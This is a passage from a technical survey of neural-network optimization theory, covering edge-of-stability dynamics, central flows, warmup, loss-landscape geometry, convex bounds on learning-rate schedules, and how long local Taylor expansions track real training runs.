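A quadratic approximation built at the first minimum multiplies the error by 1 − 0.8 × 4.43 = −2.54 at every step. The true error follows this closely for three steps, and the quadratic correctly predicts that the run cannot stay at that minimum, but it does not predict what happens next. The growing error shrinks u² − v², and at step 5 it is large enough to make 1 − η²r² negative, which makes v the larger weight. The run then settles at a minimum with a sharpness of 2.20.

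This run ends with its sharpness well below the threshold of 2.5, whereas neural networks usually end close to their thresholds. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that matrix factorization and two-layer networks often leave such a gap, and construct a simple function on which training ends with the sharpness just below 2/η. In the two-weight network, nothing raises the sharpness again once the error is gone. A run stays at the edge only if something keeps raising the sharpness while the oscillations lower it.

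### Self-stabilization

Damian and colleagues derived the downward push for a general loss. Suppose the weights have moved a distance x from a reference point along the top eigenvector e of the Hessian. To second order in x, the gradient there is

g + xSe + ½x²∇³L(e, e)

where S is the sharpness at the reference point. The middle term points along e and changes sign with x, which produces the oscillation. The last term is the one that the quadratic model lacks. S is the curvature along e, eᵀHe, so ∇³L(e, e) is the rate at which S changes as the weights move. (The eigenvector turns as well, but to first order this has no effect on S, because e is already the direction of greatest curvature.) The gradient is therefore

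g + xSe + ½x²∇S

A gradient step subtracts η times this, so it also moves the weights in the direction that lowers the sharpness. This movement has the same direction at every step because x² is positive on both sides of the oscillation. The middle terms nearly cancel from one step to the next.

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Ignoring smaller terms, Damian and colleagues obtain

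x ← −(1 + ηy) x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α = −g · ∇S is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While x is tiny, y rises steadily. When y passes zero, x starts to grow exponentially. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the cubic term outweighs α and the sharpness falls, but x keeps growing until y is negative. Then x shrinks and the cycle repeats. A change of variables turns these equations into the Lotka-Volterra predator-prey equations, a standard example of negative feedback.

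The two-weight network gives an independent check of the identity above. Near a minimum, a displacement x along the top eigenvector changes the output by x√S, so r² = Sx². Computing ∇S there shows that the cubic term shrinks u² − v² by a fraction 2ηr²/S at each step. At the threshold S = 2/η, that fraction is η²r², which matches the identity.

Damian and colleagues describe the path of the weights over many cycles as constrained optimization, in which gradient descent lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. They proved this under several conditions, including that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold and that α is positive. Their predictions of the loss and sharpness also matched experiments on standard networks. The theory explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η but not why it rises in the first place, which it assumes.

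Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, describe the recovery differently. They study a product of two weights and find that each update multiplies the difference of the squared weights by the same factor as before, 1 minus the square of η times the slope of the loss. They emphasize the direction of the top eigenvector, which turns away from the steeper weight during an instability. In the run above, it starts 76° from the u-axis and ends 33° from it. They saw similar rotations in a network trained on pictures of clothing, and cutting the learning rate reversed them at once. The rotation is compatible with self-stabilization, since the third derivative causes both. But Wang and Roberts acknowledge that their small model predicts a smooth return to stability, whereas real networks return abruptly. The equations for x and y account for the abrupt return better, because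 the push grows as x².

### Central flows

Several eigenvalues usually reach the threshold during a run, and the oscillations along their eigenvectors then interact, often chaotically. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues derived a differential equation, which they call a central flow, for the training path averaged over many oscillations. This let them avoid following the oscillations step by step.

With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the derivation takes only a few lines. Averaged over the swings, x is zero, so the middle term of the gradient disappears. The average of x² is some positive number σ², which leaves

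dθ/dt = −η(g + ½σ²∇S)

where one unit of t corresponds to one step. The size of the oscillation, σ², is still unknown. Cohen and colleagues fix it by requiring that the sharpness stay at 2/η, which is what experiments show. The rate of change of S is ηα − ½ησ²β, and setting this to zero gives σ² = 2α/β. This is the square of the amplitude at which the two pushes balance in Damian and colleagues' equations. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix takes the place of σ², and when none is, the central flow is the same as gradient flow.

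An oscillation with variance σ² along a direction of curvature 2/η also adds ½ × (2/η) × σ² = σ²/η to the loss on average. Cohen and colleagues can therefore separate the measured loss into the loss at the averaged weights, which never rises along a central flow, and a temporary part due to the oscillation. This explains how training can make steady progress while the loss curve fluctuates.

They tested the equation on six architectures, including a convolutional network, a transformer and a Mamba sequence model. The tasks were small: a subset of CIFAR-10 for the image networks and a synthetic sorting problem for the others. In each test they ran the optimizer and the central flow from the same initial weights. For a vision transformer trained at η = 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900 and a second reached it at about step 3,600. Gradient flow then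 moved steadily away from the real run, while the central flow stayed close to it. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss and the variance of the swings in each direction.

The central flow matched real runs less closely at higher learning rates. Some real runs diverged midway, which a central flow never does. ReLU activations and very large spikes also reduced the accuracy. Cross-entropy did too, for reasons Cohen and colleagues could not fully explain. In some runs, the curvature changed in ways that even a third-order expansion did not capture, and the errors built up over time.

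These tests are strong evidence that oscillations affect the long-term path mainly through their variance, but they do not show why the sharpness stops at 2/η, because the equation assumes that it does. A central flow also needs the gradient and third derivatives of the real loss at every point on its path, so it does not forecast a run from an expansion at one checkpoint. Computing the flow takes far more compute than the training it describes.

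Higher-order terms can speed up training with adaptive optimizers. Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and then removed the term that lowers the curvature. The altered flow moved into regions of higher curvature, where RMSProp uses smaller step sizes, and the loss fell more slowly. The same term slows training with plain gradient descent, because part of each step goes into keeping the curvature down.

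### Why the sharpness rises

Progressive sharpening has no generally accepted explanation. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why it occurs, and in 2024 that it was still theoretically unexplained. In their 2021 experiments, sharpness rose less in wider networks, as the linear view predicts, and also rose less in shallower networks and on easier tasks.

One partial explanation is that weights grow as a network learns. In the two-weight network, the curvature with respect to u is v², so a larger weight in one layer makes the loss steeper in the other. If training starts at u = v = 0.5, both weights have to grow to reach the target, and the sharpness rises from 0.75 to 2. If it starts at u = v = 1.5, they have to shrink, and the sharpness falls from 5.75 to 2. Damian and colleagues cite a proof that progressive sharpening occurs in a two-layer network. The proof uses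 the size of the output layer as a proxy for the sharpness. No such proof covers the deep networks in which the rise is most dramatic.

Damian and colleagues assume that α, the upward push on the sharpness, is positive throughout, including during instabilities. Wang and Roberts question this assumption because it did not clearly hold in their exploratory experiments, and they suggest that α may play a limited role. They attribute the instabilities to the weights growing once the sharpness is above 2/η. This explains what happens after the sharpness crosses that threshold, but not what raises it that far.

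Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, argue that the rise happens only under certain conditions. They trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, all variants of stochastic gradient descent with different kinds of momentum, at learning rates η from 10⁻⁷ to 1. They used batches of 4,096 images, large enough that minibatch noise mattered little. They compared the runs by effective learning rate, which is η times the total weight that the optimizer eventually gives to each gradient. For standard momentum of 0.9, the effective learning rate is 10η.

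At low and medium effective rates, the sharpness curves of all ten optimizers nearly coincided. They separated only near the edge of stability, where each followed its own threshold. For example, standard and Nesterov momentum of 0.9 have the same effective rate, but their thresholds are 38 and 13.6 divided by that rate. A convolutional network and a small vision transformer had differently shaped curves, but these reached the same edge of stability when the optimizer was the same. Lee and Lee conclude that the tendency to sharpen depends on the model and its loss, while the optimizer and learning rate determine whether sharpening appears. At high learning rates, sharpness falls during training because the level at which it settles is below its initial value.

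Part of this condition is true by definition, since a quantity that ends below its starting value has not risen overall. The overlap between optimizers is more informative because it rules out explanations of the rise that depend on a particular kind of momentum. Lee and Lee also report a third range, at very low learning rates, where the sharpness falls slightly. But every run had 200,000 steps, so the slowest runs covered very little of the gradient flow. With plain gradient descent, a run at η = 10⁻⁷ went only as far as a run at η = 0.01 goes in two steps. The fall may therefore be the brief initial dip that Cohen and colleagues had already seen, and the overlapping curves are consistent with this.

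### Learning-rate warmup

Practitioners often start a run with a very small learning rate and raise it to its peak over the first few hundred or thousand steps. The quadratic model does little to explain this practice. In that model the curvature is constant, so a learning rate that is too high at the first step is still too high later.

Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, argue that warmup works by lowering the curvature. As η rises, the threshold 2/η falls. When it drops slightly below the sharpness, training becomes mildly unstable and the weights move to a flatter region, much as in a small catapult. If η starts at its peak, the instability can be too violent for the run to recover. In their measurements on image and translation models, the sharpness stayed close to 2/η for much of the warmup, including when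 they lengthened or shortened it.

Their most convincing comparison used a wide residual network without batch normalization, at a peak learning rate of 0.1. Without warmup, training diverged within three steps. With 1,000 steps of warmup, the sharpness fell gradually and training succeeded. Training also succeeded without warmup when they chose the initial weights by MetaInit, a method that starts the network in a region of low curvature. Test accuracy was 97.2% with warmup and 97.1% with MetaInit. Since MetaInit lowers the curvature in a different way, its success is better evidence for the role of curvature than the fall in sharpness during warmup alone.

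Initial sharpness does not always predict whether warmup is necessary. Some transformers began below the threshold and diverged anyway, because their sharpness rose rapidly in the first few steps. Warmup alone was not enough for a six-layer transformer without normalization layers, whose initial gradient had a length of around 10²⁰. It trained only after Gilmer and colleagues also cut its initial weights to a quarter of their size and capped the length of its gradients. A wide residual network with batch normalization gained nothing from warmup at the learning rates they tried.

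## The view that the landscape is simpler at a coarse scale

At the edge of stability, the local quadratic model can fail within a few steps, yet the loss keeps falling over thousands of steps. Some researchers have therefore studied the loss over much longer distances, up to the full distance between the initial and final weights. On that scale it often looks smooth, and sometimes almost convex. A convex function lies on or above all its tangents, and any local minimum it has is also a global minimum. If training behaved as it does on a convex function, many existing theorems would apply to it.

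### The straight line from start to solution

In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) evaluated the loss along the straight line from the initial weights θ₀ to the final weights θ_T, given by (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_T for α from 0 to 1. They tried seven models, including digit classifiers, a convolutional network and a recurrent language model. In most, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line, in a roughly convex curve. The convolutional network had a wide but low barrier near the start, and in one generative model the line crossed a poor local minimum that training had gone around. They concluded that these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize".

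Later work weakened that conclusion. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, trained hundreds of small classifiers. With plain stochastic gradient descent at learning rates up to 0.03, the loss fell all along the line in every case. At a learning rate of 1.0, it rose somewhere along the line in 71% of cases. Adam and batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside the network over each minibatch, also made such rises more common. All three changes tend to move the weights further. Yet the networks whose loss rose along the line trained without much difficulty.

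The two-weight network's catapult run also fails the test. The loss halfway along the straight line between the run's start and end points is 0.030, a hundred times its starting value.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a network is close to linear. Lucas and colleagues proved that, for squared error, the loss must fall along the whole line if the path of the network's outputs turns through less than 90° in total. A linearized network meets this condition because its outputs follow a straight path, but a network that is far from linear can meet it too.

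Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, found no reliable link between test accuracy and the shape of the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the loss along this line stayed near the level of random guessing until close to the trained weights. Training on less data lowered both the barriers and the accuracy. In runs whose line crossed a barrier, they retrained from the weights at the barrier's highest point. The new runs reached higher accuracy, and their lines had no barrier.

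A more basic problem is that a line shows the curvature in only one direction. Along the line from u = v = 1.5 to the solution u = v = 1, the two-weight network's loss is convex, and its curvature falls from 5.75 to 2. But at the starting point, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −1.25 in the perpendicular direction.

### Paths between solutions

Along a straight line between two minima of a convex function, the loss never rises above the higher of the two. Neural-network losses don't have this property. Lucas and colleagues found barriers between separately trained solutions, but none between those same solutions and unrelated starting points.

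A path of low loss can connect two solutions even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. In the two-weight network, u = 2, v = ½ and u = ½, v = 2 both have zero loss, and the loss halfway between them is 0.158. But the curve uv = 1 joins them, and the loss is zero everywhere on it. In 2018, Felix Draxler, Timur Garipov and their colleagues found similar curved paths of nearly constant low loss between real networks trained from different initial weights. The existence of such paths is called mode connectivity.

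Linear mode connectivity is a stronger property, in which even the straight line between two solutions has no barrier. Lucas and colleagues report that Jonathan Frankle and colleagues showed networks with a shared initialization can have it. But a shared random initialization isn't always enough. Vlaar and Frankle cite a 2020 study by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, in which two ResNet-50 networks trained from the same random weights had a barrier between them, while two trained from the same pretrained weights had none. The pretrained pair seems to have ended in one basin that looks convex on this scale, but the landscape contains many such basins.

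In some very wide networks, a path provably joins any two solutions without the loss exceeding the higher of their two losses. Such paths exist if every sublevel set, meaning the set of all weight settings with a loss of at most some chosen value, is connected. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proved that every sublevel set is connected for networks whose first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons, where N is the number of training examples. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduced the requirement to N + 1. The later layers must get narrower toward the output, the training inputs must be distinct, and the loss must be convex in the outputs. The activation must be strictly increasing or decreasing and piecewise linear without being linear, or meet a slightly more general condition. Leaky ReLU qualifies because it has a small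 positive slope for negative inputs, whereas ordinary ReLU is flat there and does not qualify.

The two-weight network shows why one extra neuron helps. It fits its target at both u = v = 1 and u = v = −1, but any path between them must cross a point where u or v is zero and the loss is ½. An extra neuron adds a second pair of weights, so the output becomes u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, and the path can start from u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = 0.

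1. Move u₂ to −1, which changes nothing because v₂ is zero.
2. Lower v₁ from 1 to 0 while lowering v₂ from 0 to −1, which keeps the output at 1.
3. Move u₁ to −1, which changes nothing because v₁ is now zero.
4. Lower v₁ to −1 while raising v₂ back to 0, and then return u₂ to 0.

The loss stays at zero throughout. Nguyen's proof also frees a neuron by setting its outgoing weights to zero. Two-layer networks with only N neurons can have disconnected minima.

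CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem would need a first layer of 50,001 neurons. It also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the paths. *Training (very) deep ResNets* (Peyré, 2026) gives an example in which the landscape has no bad local minima but is still hard to descend. The example is a linear residual network whose L layers share one complex weight w, so the network multiplies its input by (1 + w/L)^L. With eight layers, eight perfect solutions surround a saddle at w = −8. Moving w one unit from the saddle changes the multiplier by only 0.00000006, so gradient descent starting nearby would barely move.

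### Gradients that point toward the end of the run

In *No Wrong Turns*, Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2024) measured how gradients along the training path align with the direction to the final weights. They trained a network to find its final weights w*, then repeated the identical run. At each step they computed the cosine of the angle between the minibatch gradient g and w − w*, where w is the current weights. If the cosine is positive, a small enough step along −g brings the weights closer to w*. They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a transformer language model on the small WikiText-2 dataset, and two networks that label aerial images. The cosine was almost always positive and changed little for most of training. It was also very small, mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02 on CIFAR-10.

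Their convergence guarantee comes from expanding the squared distance to w* after one step:

‖w − ηg − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − 2η gᵀ(w − w*) + η²‖g‖²

Suppose that gᵀ(w − w*) is always at least p‖w − w*‖² and that ‖g‖ is at most q‖w − w*‖. With η = p/q², each step multiplies the squared distance to w* by at most 1 − p²/q². This convergence is exponential and requires neither convexity nor a bound on the Hessian, but it can be slow. If the cosine of the angle between g and w − w* is 0.01, the best possible step removes only one part in 10,000 of the squared distance, so halving the distance takes about 14,000 steps.

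The guarantee does not cover the end of training for the ImageNet and WikiText-2 networks. These networks did not fit their training data perfectly, so their minibatch gradients stayed large as w approached w*, and no fixed q could hold.

The measurement is also biased, because the run itself determines w*. Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that even a random walk in a high-dimensional space has a positive cosine with its own end point, of about 1/√n with n steps left. With 10,000 steps left, that is 0.01, about the size they measured on CIFAR-10. A positive cosine is therefore weak evidence, but a stable one is better evidence because a random walk's cosine doubles whenever the number of remaining steps falls to a quarter. They also constructed two simple functions on which the cosine often turned negative. One was convex but had very noisy gradients, so convexity doesn't guarantee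 a positive cosine.

### Learning-rate schedules and convex bounds

For a convex loss, the excess L(w) − L(w*) is at most ∇L(w)ᵀ(w − w*). Putting this into the expansion above and summing over a run of T steps gives a bound on the average loss, weighted by the learning rate. On average, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most

D²/(2Σηₜ) + A²Σηₜ²/(2Σηₜ)

where D is the initial distance to the minimum, A² bounds the mean squared length of the minibatch gradients, and ηₜ is the learning rate at step t. Larger steps shrink the first term and enlarge the second.

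In 2023, Aaron Defazio and colleagues proved a similar bound for the loss at the last step, with an extra term that depends mostly on recent learning rates. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared this bound with language-model training. They focused mainly on the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant after warmup and then lowers it to zero in a cooldown near the end. Under this schedule, the loss falls slowly for most of the run and drops sharply during the cooldown.

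The bound has the same shape. For D = A = 1 and 10,000 steps, with no warmup and a cooldown over the last 2,000 steps, the best peak rate gives a bound of 0.050 at step 4,000, 0.039 at step 8,000 and 0.022 at the end. The best final value for a constant rate is 0.033, because the extra term grows with the logarithm of T, and the cooldown removes that growth. A cosine-shaped decay gives a final value of 0.021, and a linear decay over the whole run gives 0.020.

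Schaipp and colleagues also used the bound to make predictions. It implies that the best peak learning rate for full linear decay is about twice the best rate for a 20% cooldown, and this held almost exactly for a model with 124 million parameters. It also implies that a run extended to twice its planned length should continue at 0.525 times the original learning rate. Using that rate lowered the final loss by about 0.01, an improvement they estimate would otherwise have taken 6% more training. These results are more convincing than the resemblance between the curves, since the bound could easily have given the wrong factors.

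They say they cannot explain why it works. The theorem is about stochastic gradient descent on convex problems, and they mostly trained with AdamW on non-convex ones. The theorem also assumes that gradients stay bounded, so it has no stability limit and gives a finite loss at any learning rate, including those at which a real run diverges.

*Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) replaces the minimum loss, D and A with fitted constants that no longer have their physical meaning. When fitted to the first half of a run, the formula closely predicted the second half for image classifiers and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The formula also predicts that the best peak learning rate falls as 1/√T, but support for this is more mixed. Earlier studies listed in the paper found exponents between 0.125 and 0.70 instead of 0.5, and some assumed no dependence on T.

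This may be partly because the proof uses very little of convexity. Bu and colleagues note that the inequality needs to hold only at the points that training visits, relative to the minimum and to one another. The landscape can have any shape elsewhere. In the two-weight network at u = v = 1.5, with the minimum at u = v = 1, the excess loss is 0.781, below the 1.875 on the right side of the inequality, so the inequality holds despite the negative eigenvalue.

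In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) tested a condition weaker than convexity on a language model with 160 million parameters and on a small image classifier. They divided ∇L(w)ᵀ(w − w*) by the excess loss, where w* is the weights at the end of the run, and found a positive ratio at nearly every point. Convexity requires a ratio of at least 1. At u = v = 0.1 in the two-weight network, the ratio is 0.36, which passes their test but violates the convex inequality. If the smallest ratio were 0.36, the bound on the average loss would be only 2.8 times larger, and fitted constants would absorb that factor. A good fit could therefore come from a convex loss or from one that meets only the weaker condition along the path.

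### A valley with a sloping floor

In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain the drop in loss during cooldown by picturing the landscape as a valley with steep sides and a river along its gently sloping floor. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides while moving quickly downstream. The bouncing hides this progress until the cooldown lets the weights settle toward the river.

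Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest eigenvector of the Hessian. Wen and colleagues assume that all other directions are much steeper and that the river turns slowly, and they prove that gradient descent then follows the river at a speed proportional to the learning rate. For minibatch noise and a straight river, they prove that the expected loss is approximately the loss on the river plus a term proportional to the learning rate, like the noise floor of the quadratic model. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the picture to momentum, which speeds up progress along the river by allowing a higher learning rate.

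To test the picture, Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 at a constant learning rate and saved checkpoints after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss along the line between the two checkpoints dipped in the middle, like a cross-section of a valley. When they instead lowered the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell steadily along the line. Belloni and colleagues found both patterns in their language model and their image classifier.

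But a convex quadratic also predicts the dip in loss between checkpoints. If two checkpoints fluctuate independently around the same minimum, their midpoint has half the variance of either one, and so half the excess loss. The simplest river valley that Wen and colleagues give, ½γx² − y with γ > 0, is also convex. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) suggests that the river may be long and convex instead of winding. Evidence that the river winds would have to show the flattest direction turning during training, which the loss along a line between two checkpoints cannot show.

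Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable words are. In a toy language where each city has its own distribution of residents' names, the total curvature for a city is 1 − Σpⱼ², where pⱼ is the probability of the j-th name. This is 0.5 for two equally likely names, but about 0.02 if one of the two has a 99% probability. Uncertain predictions therefore form the valley's steep sides, while near-certain facts lie along the river. Belloni and colleagues saw the same loss patterns in an image classifier, so the valley, if it is real, is not specific to language.

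The model's practical implications have held up better than its geometric assumptions. It implies that a cooldown also makes progress along the river, so training can continue from the cooled-down checkpoint without losing that progress. Wen and colleagues did this in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and got lower losses than by returning to the checkpoint before the cooldown. However, the theorems require a clear gap between the curvature along the river and the curvature in every other direction, and the power-law spectra that Meterez and colleagues measured in a language model have no such gap.

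## How long a local expansion predicts a training run

Researchers test how long a local expansion predicts training by stopping a run at a checkpoint, replacing the network or its loss with an expansion around that point, and continuing training on the replacement. They then compare the outcome with the run that kept the real network. The prediction window is the share of the full run over which the two agree to a stated accuracy. In the language model where this window has been measured best, it is close to zero early in training and reaches a tenth of the run near the end. The falling learning rate may account for much of that growth.

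### Image networks linearized partway through training

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a small residual network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. A full run lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. After a chosen number of epochs, they linearized the network around its current weights and trained only the linearized version from then on.

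A network linearized at its random initial weights performed poorly. Training it normally for three or four epochs before linearizing it cut its final error by at least a factor of three. When linearized after 30 to 90 epochs (15% to 45% of the full run), it essentially matched a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

They also tracked how fast the neural tangent kernel changed. They measured the distance between two kernels as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, treating each matrix as one long vector, so rescaling the whole kernel does not count as a change. Over intervals of 0.4 epochs, the kernel changed quickly at first, then within a few epochs settled to a slower, roughly constant rate and kept changing for the rest of training. Around the same time, the run became much less sensitive to minibatch noise. When they split a run into two copies that then saw different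 minibatches, the copies ended with an error barrier on the straight line between them only if the split came in the first two or three epochs.

A linearization at the initial weights therefore describes ordinary training of these networks poorly. We learn less about the prediction window from this experiment, because it compares final errors and not paths, and a linearized network can reach the same error by a different path. Fort and colleagues also stopped each linearized run at its lowest test error, which favours the linearized network. In a supplement, they calculated whether each step would lower the loss under the local quadratic model, and found that it would after the early phase. But the calculation assumes that the quadratic model is accurate, so we can't use it to find out how long the model stays accurate.

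### The window in a language model

Meterez and colleagues measured the window directly in the 150-million-parameter transformer whose spectra they also computed. They trained it on 3 billion tokens with Adam, raising the learning rate over the first 10% of the run and then lowering it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run.

From each checkpoint, they trained for another 300 million tokens on an expansion around that checkpoint. One version linearized the network and kept the cross-entropy loss. The other used the quadratic built on the Gauss-Newton matrix. They started Adam from its saved state and kept the real run's learning-rate schedule. They then put a running average of the resulting weights back into the real network and measured its true loss.

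An expansion counted as accurate while its loss differed from the real run's by at most 10% of the real run's improvement since the checkpoint. For example, if the real loss has fallen from 3.00 to 2.90, the weights trained on the expansion must give a loss between 2.89 and 2.91. The table shows how long each expansion stayed accurate, as a percentage of the whole run. No entry can exceed 10, because each continuation covered only a tenth of the run.

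| Batch size (sequences) | Expansion | From 10% | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearized network | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearized network | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearized network | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
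| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

The entries are all close to multiples of 0.32, which suggests about 31 evaluations per continuation. An entry of 0.0 would then mean that the expansion had failed by the first evaluation, after about 10 million tokens. The criterion is strict at that point because the real loss has barely changed, so 10% of the improvement is tiny.

How long the linearized network predicts training depends much more on the amount of data than on the number of steps. Each sequence has 1,024 tokens, so the whole run takes about 2.9 million steps at a batch size of 1 and about 2,900 at a batch size of 1,024. From the halfway checkpoint, the linearized network therefore predicts about 29,000 steps at the smallest batch size and only about 65 at the largest.

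The windows from the nine checkpoints between 10% and 90% of the run add up to 24% to 35% of the run for the linearized network, depending on the batch size, and 16% to 28% for the quadratic. Most of that comes from the last three checkpoints. Covering the run without gaps would require a new linearization about every 1% of the run around the halfway point and, at the two smaller batch sizes, a new quadratic more often than every 0.3%.

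In *How far does Taylor's Theorem take us in deep learning?*, a 2026 conference talk on these results, Kakade says the linearized models track the true loss "for a meaningful window". This fairly describes the second half of the run. It is less accurate for the quadratic, whose window at the two smaller batch sizes is still under 2% at the 70% checkpoint. The windows also do not always lengthen. When training continued from the final checkpoint, past the planned end of the run, the quadratic's window at the largest batch size dropped back to 5.8%.

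A quadratic can still be useful outside these windows. Abreu and colleagues completed most of a small model's pretraining with twenty Gauss-Newton quadratics, though they needed the quadratics only to find good steps, not to reproduce another optimizer's path.

Theorists have started to build on the result. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses the same local quadratic to study the effect of harmful examples planted in the training data, and limits its analysis to a short time around a checkpoint. Stability analyses often simplify further. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* holds Adam's per-weight step sizes fixed over a short simulation and calls this an idealization. Those step sizes kept adapting in the window experiment, so its results do not directly support a model that freezes them.

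### A shorter journey or a straighter landscape

An expansion might last longer near the end of training because the landscape there is closer to its linear or quadratic approximation, or because the weights don't travel as far. Cosine decay makes these explanations hard to tell apart because it lowers the learning rate as training proceeds. Averaged over each continuation, the learning rate is about 99% of its peak after the 10% checkpoint, 55% after the halfway checkpoint and 11% after the 90% checkpoint.

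In the two-weight network, the learning rate alone can change how many steps a linearization stays accurate, even though the loss landscape is the same. Suppose training starts at u = v = 0.5, with the network linearized there and judged by the same 10% criterion. The linearized network eventually fails because it takes both weights to 1.25, where the true loss is 0.158, instead of to 1. It stays within the criterion for about 35 steps with η = 0.01 and about 350 with η = 0.001.

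The lengthening of the window is not, by itself, evidence that the landscape changes, because the fivefold drop in the learning rate after the halfway checkpoint could explain it. If the language model behaved like the example, which has no minibatch noise, the drop would stretch a 1% window to only about 5%, and the measured window at the 90% checkpoint is at least 10%. But when noise dominates, the weights move in a random walk, and the distance they cover grows only as the square root of the number of steps. A fivefold smaller step then needs 25 times as many steps to go equally far, which is more than enough to explain the table.

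Meterez and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate after warmup, and the expansions tracked those runs very poorly. This is the most important qualification to their result, since it means that having seen a lot of data does not make a network predictable. Weight averaging is also unlikely to explain the result, because the constant-rate runs used it too. Averaging does help the expansions somewhat, because just after a checkpoint the real run and its replacement share most of the weights in the average, and this overlap lasts longer late in training.

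The spectra support the same conclusion. They changed little over the second half of the cosine-decay runs, while the quadratic's window at a batch size of 1 grew from nothing measurable to 9% or more. The late landscape is therefore not flatter in the usual sense. The window depends on how fast the Jacobian and the Hessian change as the weights move. Both could change more slowly late in training, but the eigenvalues at one point give no information about that, and Meterez and colleagues did not measure those rates.

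Another suspected cause is that runs with a constant learning rate stay at the edge of stability. A quadratic approximation cannot stabilize itself there as a real network does, so small errors can grow quickly. Lowering the learning rate moves the run away from that edge.

Experiments by Fort and colleagues help separate these explanations, at least for image networks. With a constant learning rate, the kernel still changed rapidly at first and slowly later, so the schedule alone didn't cause the slowdown. They also compared linearized training with ordinary training at the lowest learning rate that still converged within 1,000 epochs. After the first few epochs, the two reached about the same error. At normal learning rates, the gap persisted until somewhere between epochs 30 and 90. This suggests that the landscape becomes more nearly linear very early, and that large steps cause most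 of the later disagreement.

The obvious experiment for a language model would be to expand around one checkpoint, such as one halfway through training, then continue at several learning rates and record how far the weights move. If the window always ended at about the same distance, then the distance moved would explain how long the window lasts. Comparing that distance across checkpoints would then show whether the landscape itself had changed. Until someone does this, it seems safest to assume that the 10% figure holds only for runs whose learning rate has already fallen a long way. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the long windows would probably appear only in the cooldown.

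### What more terms can add

An expansion can also include higher-order terms. Bai, Krause and colleagues (*Taylorized Training*, 2020) expanded a network's output around its initial weights to each order from first to fourth, and trained each expansion on CIFAR-10 with the same settings as the full network. They used two convolutional and two residual networks, cross-entropy loss and the largest learning rate at which the full network trained stably.

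For the smallest network, test accuracy was 41.3% at first order, 61.6% at second, 69.3% at third and 71.8% at fourth, compared with 81.6% for the full network. For the largest, accuracy rose from 55.3% at first order to 78.7% at fourth, compared with 91.7% for the full network. Higher-order expansions also behaved more like the full network. In the smallest network, the cosine similarity between the changes in the expansion's outputs and those in the full network's outputs stayed above 0.8 for the whole run at third and fourth order. Bai and colleagues point out that this improvement was not guaranteed, because extra terms may not help once the weights have moved far from the reference point.

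Bai and colleagues' theorem predicts a smaller gap than the experiments show. For a two-layer network of width m, trained for a fixed time with very small steps, the gap between the full network and its k-th-order expansion is at most of order m^(−k/2). At a width of 10,000, ignoring constant factors, this bound is 0.01 for the linearized network (k = 1) and 0.00000001 for the fourth-order expansion. Bai and colleagues consider the theorem relevant mainly to the initial stage of practical training because it does not cover large learning rates. Settings that suit the linearized network can also make the full network perform worse. In an earlier result they cite, a linearized network reached about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the full network reached only about 70% with the same settings.

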